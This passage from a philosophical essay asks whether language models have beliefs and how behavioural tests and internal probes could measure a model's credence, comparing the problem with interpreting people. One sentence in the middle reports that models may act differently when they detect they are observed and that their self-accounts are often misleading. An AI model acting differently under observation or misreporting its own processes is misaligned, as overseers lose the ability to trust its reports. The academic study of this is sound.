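- the tools available, such as a search engine or email
- the earlier conversation that the model can still draw on

They recommend severe tests, an idea from the philosopher Deborah Mayo. A test is severe if a false hypothesis would almost certainly fail it. Asking a model once whether multivitamins work is not a severe test of what it believes, because a model that only repeated popular opinion could give the same answer. A more severe test would check whether the model also budgets for multivitamins, recommends them to different patients and keeps its view when a user confidently disagrees.

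Friedman and Duede describe an experiment of this kind by Geng and colleagues. Models gave an opinion, for example on banning single-use plastics, and then made a related choice, such as between disposable and reusable utensils. After the models debated the issue or read about it, their stated opinions shifted significantly, and their choices shifted too. Friedman and Duede point out that this matters for deciding how far to trust a model after a long conversation, whether or not it has beliefs. In another of their examples, false statements tend to appear in more story-like text, so we can tell which outputs need extra checking without finding a truth direction.

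Some philosophers think that a model's behaviour is enough to justify attributing beliefs to it. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, report an argument by Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever that starts from our everyday practice of saying that models answer questions. According to this argument, only something with beliefs and intentions can answer a question, so if we are justified in saying that models answer, we are also justified in attributing beliefs and intentions to them. Even if this argument is right, we can't use it to determine whether a model's credence about multivitamins is 0.80 or 0.35.

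The main problem with relying on behaviour is that the indeterminacy first arose there. Quine's linguist could observe behaviour in many settings, and Lewis's perverse interpretation fits everything Karl does. Friedman and Duede also acknowledge that what a model does in one setting may not carry over to another, that models may behave differently when they detect that they are being observed, and that their accounts of their own processes are often misleading. Behaviour can also reveal less than a probe does, as it did when Villuri and colleagues' model answered YES to every conclusion.

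The fish research suggests a better way to combine behavioural and internal evidence. Researchers used behaviour to work out what to look for, and then found it by looking inside the fish. Similarly, if a model's advice about multivitamins changed with the user's confidence but its shopping lists did not, we could check which direction showed the same contrast. Friedman and Duede don't oppose this approach, since they accept that internal methods may produce important results.

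### Whether people have the same problem

Quine and Davidson were writing about people, so if rival interpretations are a reason to doubt that machines have beliefs, they seem to be an equally good reason to doubt that people do. Goedecke makes this reply for interpretability in general. The question of whether the concepts we find in a network are real or merely useful also arises for the concepts we use to describe people, and hardly anyone thinks we should stop interpreting people. Chalmers similarly answers the objection that models make too many mistakes to have beliefs by pointing out that people also give many wrong answers.

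This is a good reply to anyone who argues that a model has no beliefs because several interpretations fit it. But it gives no positive reason to think the model has beliefs, since rival interpretations also fit a thermostat. It also assumes that the problem is about equally serious in both cases, which is doubtful for three reasons.

Because people share a biology, we can assume when we interpret strangers that they see roughly what we see, get hungry and dislike pain, which excludes many strange combinations of belief and desire. Herrmann and Levinstein note that we share no evolutionary or cultural history with language models, whose architecture is also unlike a brain. Training on human text may replace some of this common ground. It gives us reason to expect a model to connect umbrellas with rain, but much less reason to expect it to want to stay dry. Rival interpretations with strange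 desires are therefore harder to exclude for a model than for a person.

People's beliefs are also fairly stable from day to day. A model's answers can change with the wording of a prompt, and Millière and Buckner report that Goldstein and Levinstein regard this as a challenge to the idea that models have stable beliefs. Chalmers suggests treating such cases as what the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel calls in-between believing, where a person has no definite belief but may have something like a belief in particular contexts. This fits a model's answers about multivitamins if they change whenever we rephrase the question, but not its consistent answers about Paris. Sensitivity to wording can make one direction give different readings for two prompts, which is a separate problem from two directions giving different readings for the same prompt.

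Access to a model's internals could rule out many interpretations that would remain open for a human being. We can also restart a model from exactly the same state a thousand times, which we can't do with a person.

Access to a model's activations also lets us ask which internal quantity is its credence, a question we hardly ever ask about people. We can say that Ann is fairly sure multivitamins don't work without meaning that a particular pattern of activity in her brain has the value 0.8, and we wouldn't take this back if neuroscientists found three patterns that fitted equally well. The comparison with people therefore helps defend the claim that a model has beliefs, but not the claim that a particular direction measures them. If two brain scanners gave Ann credences of 0.80 and 0.35 in the same statement, we would still believe she had an opinion, but we would stop trusting at least one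 of the scanners.
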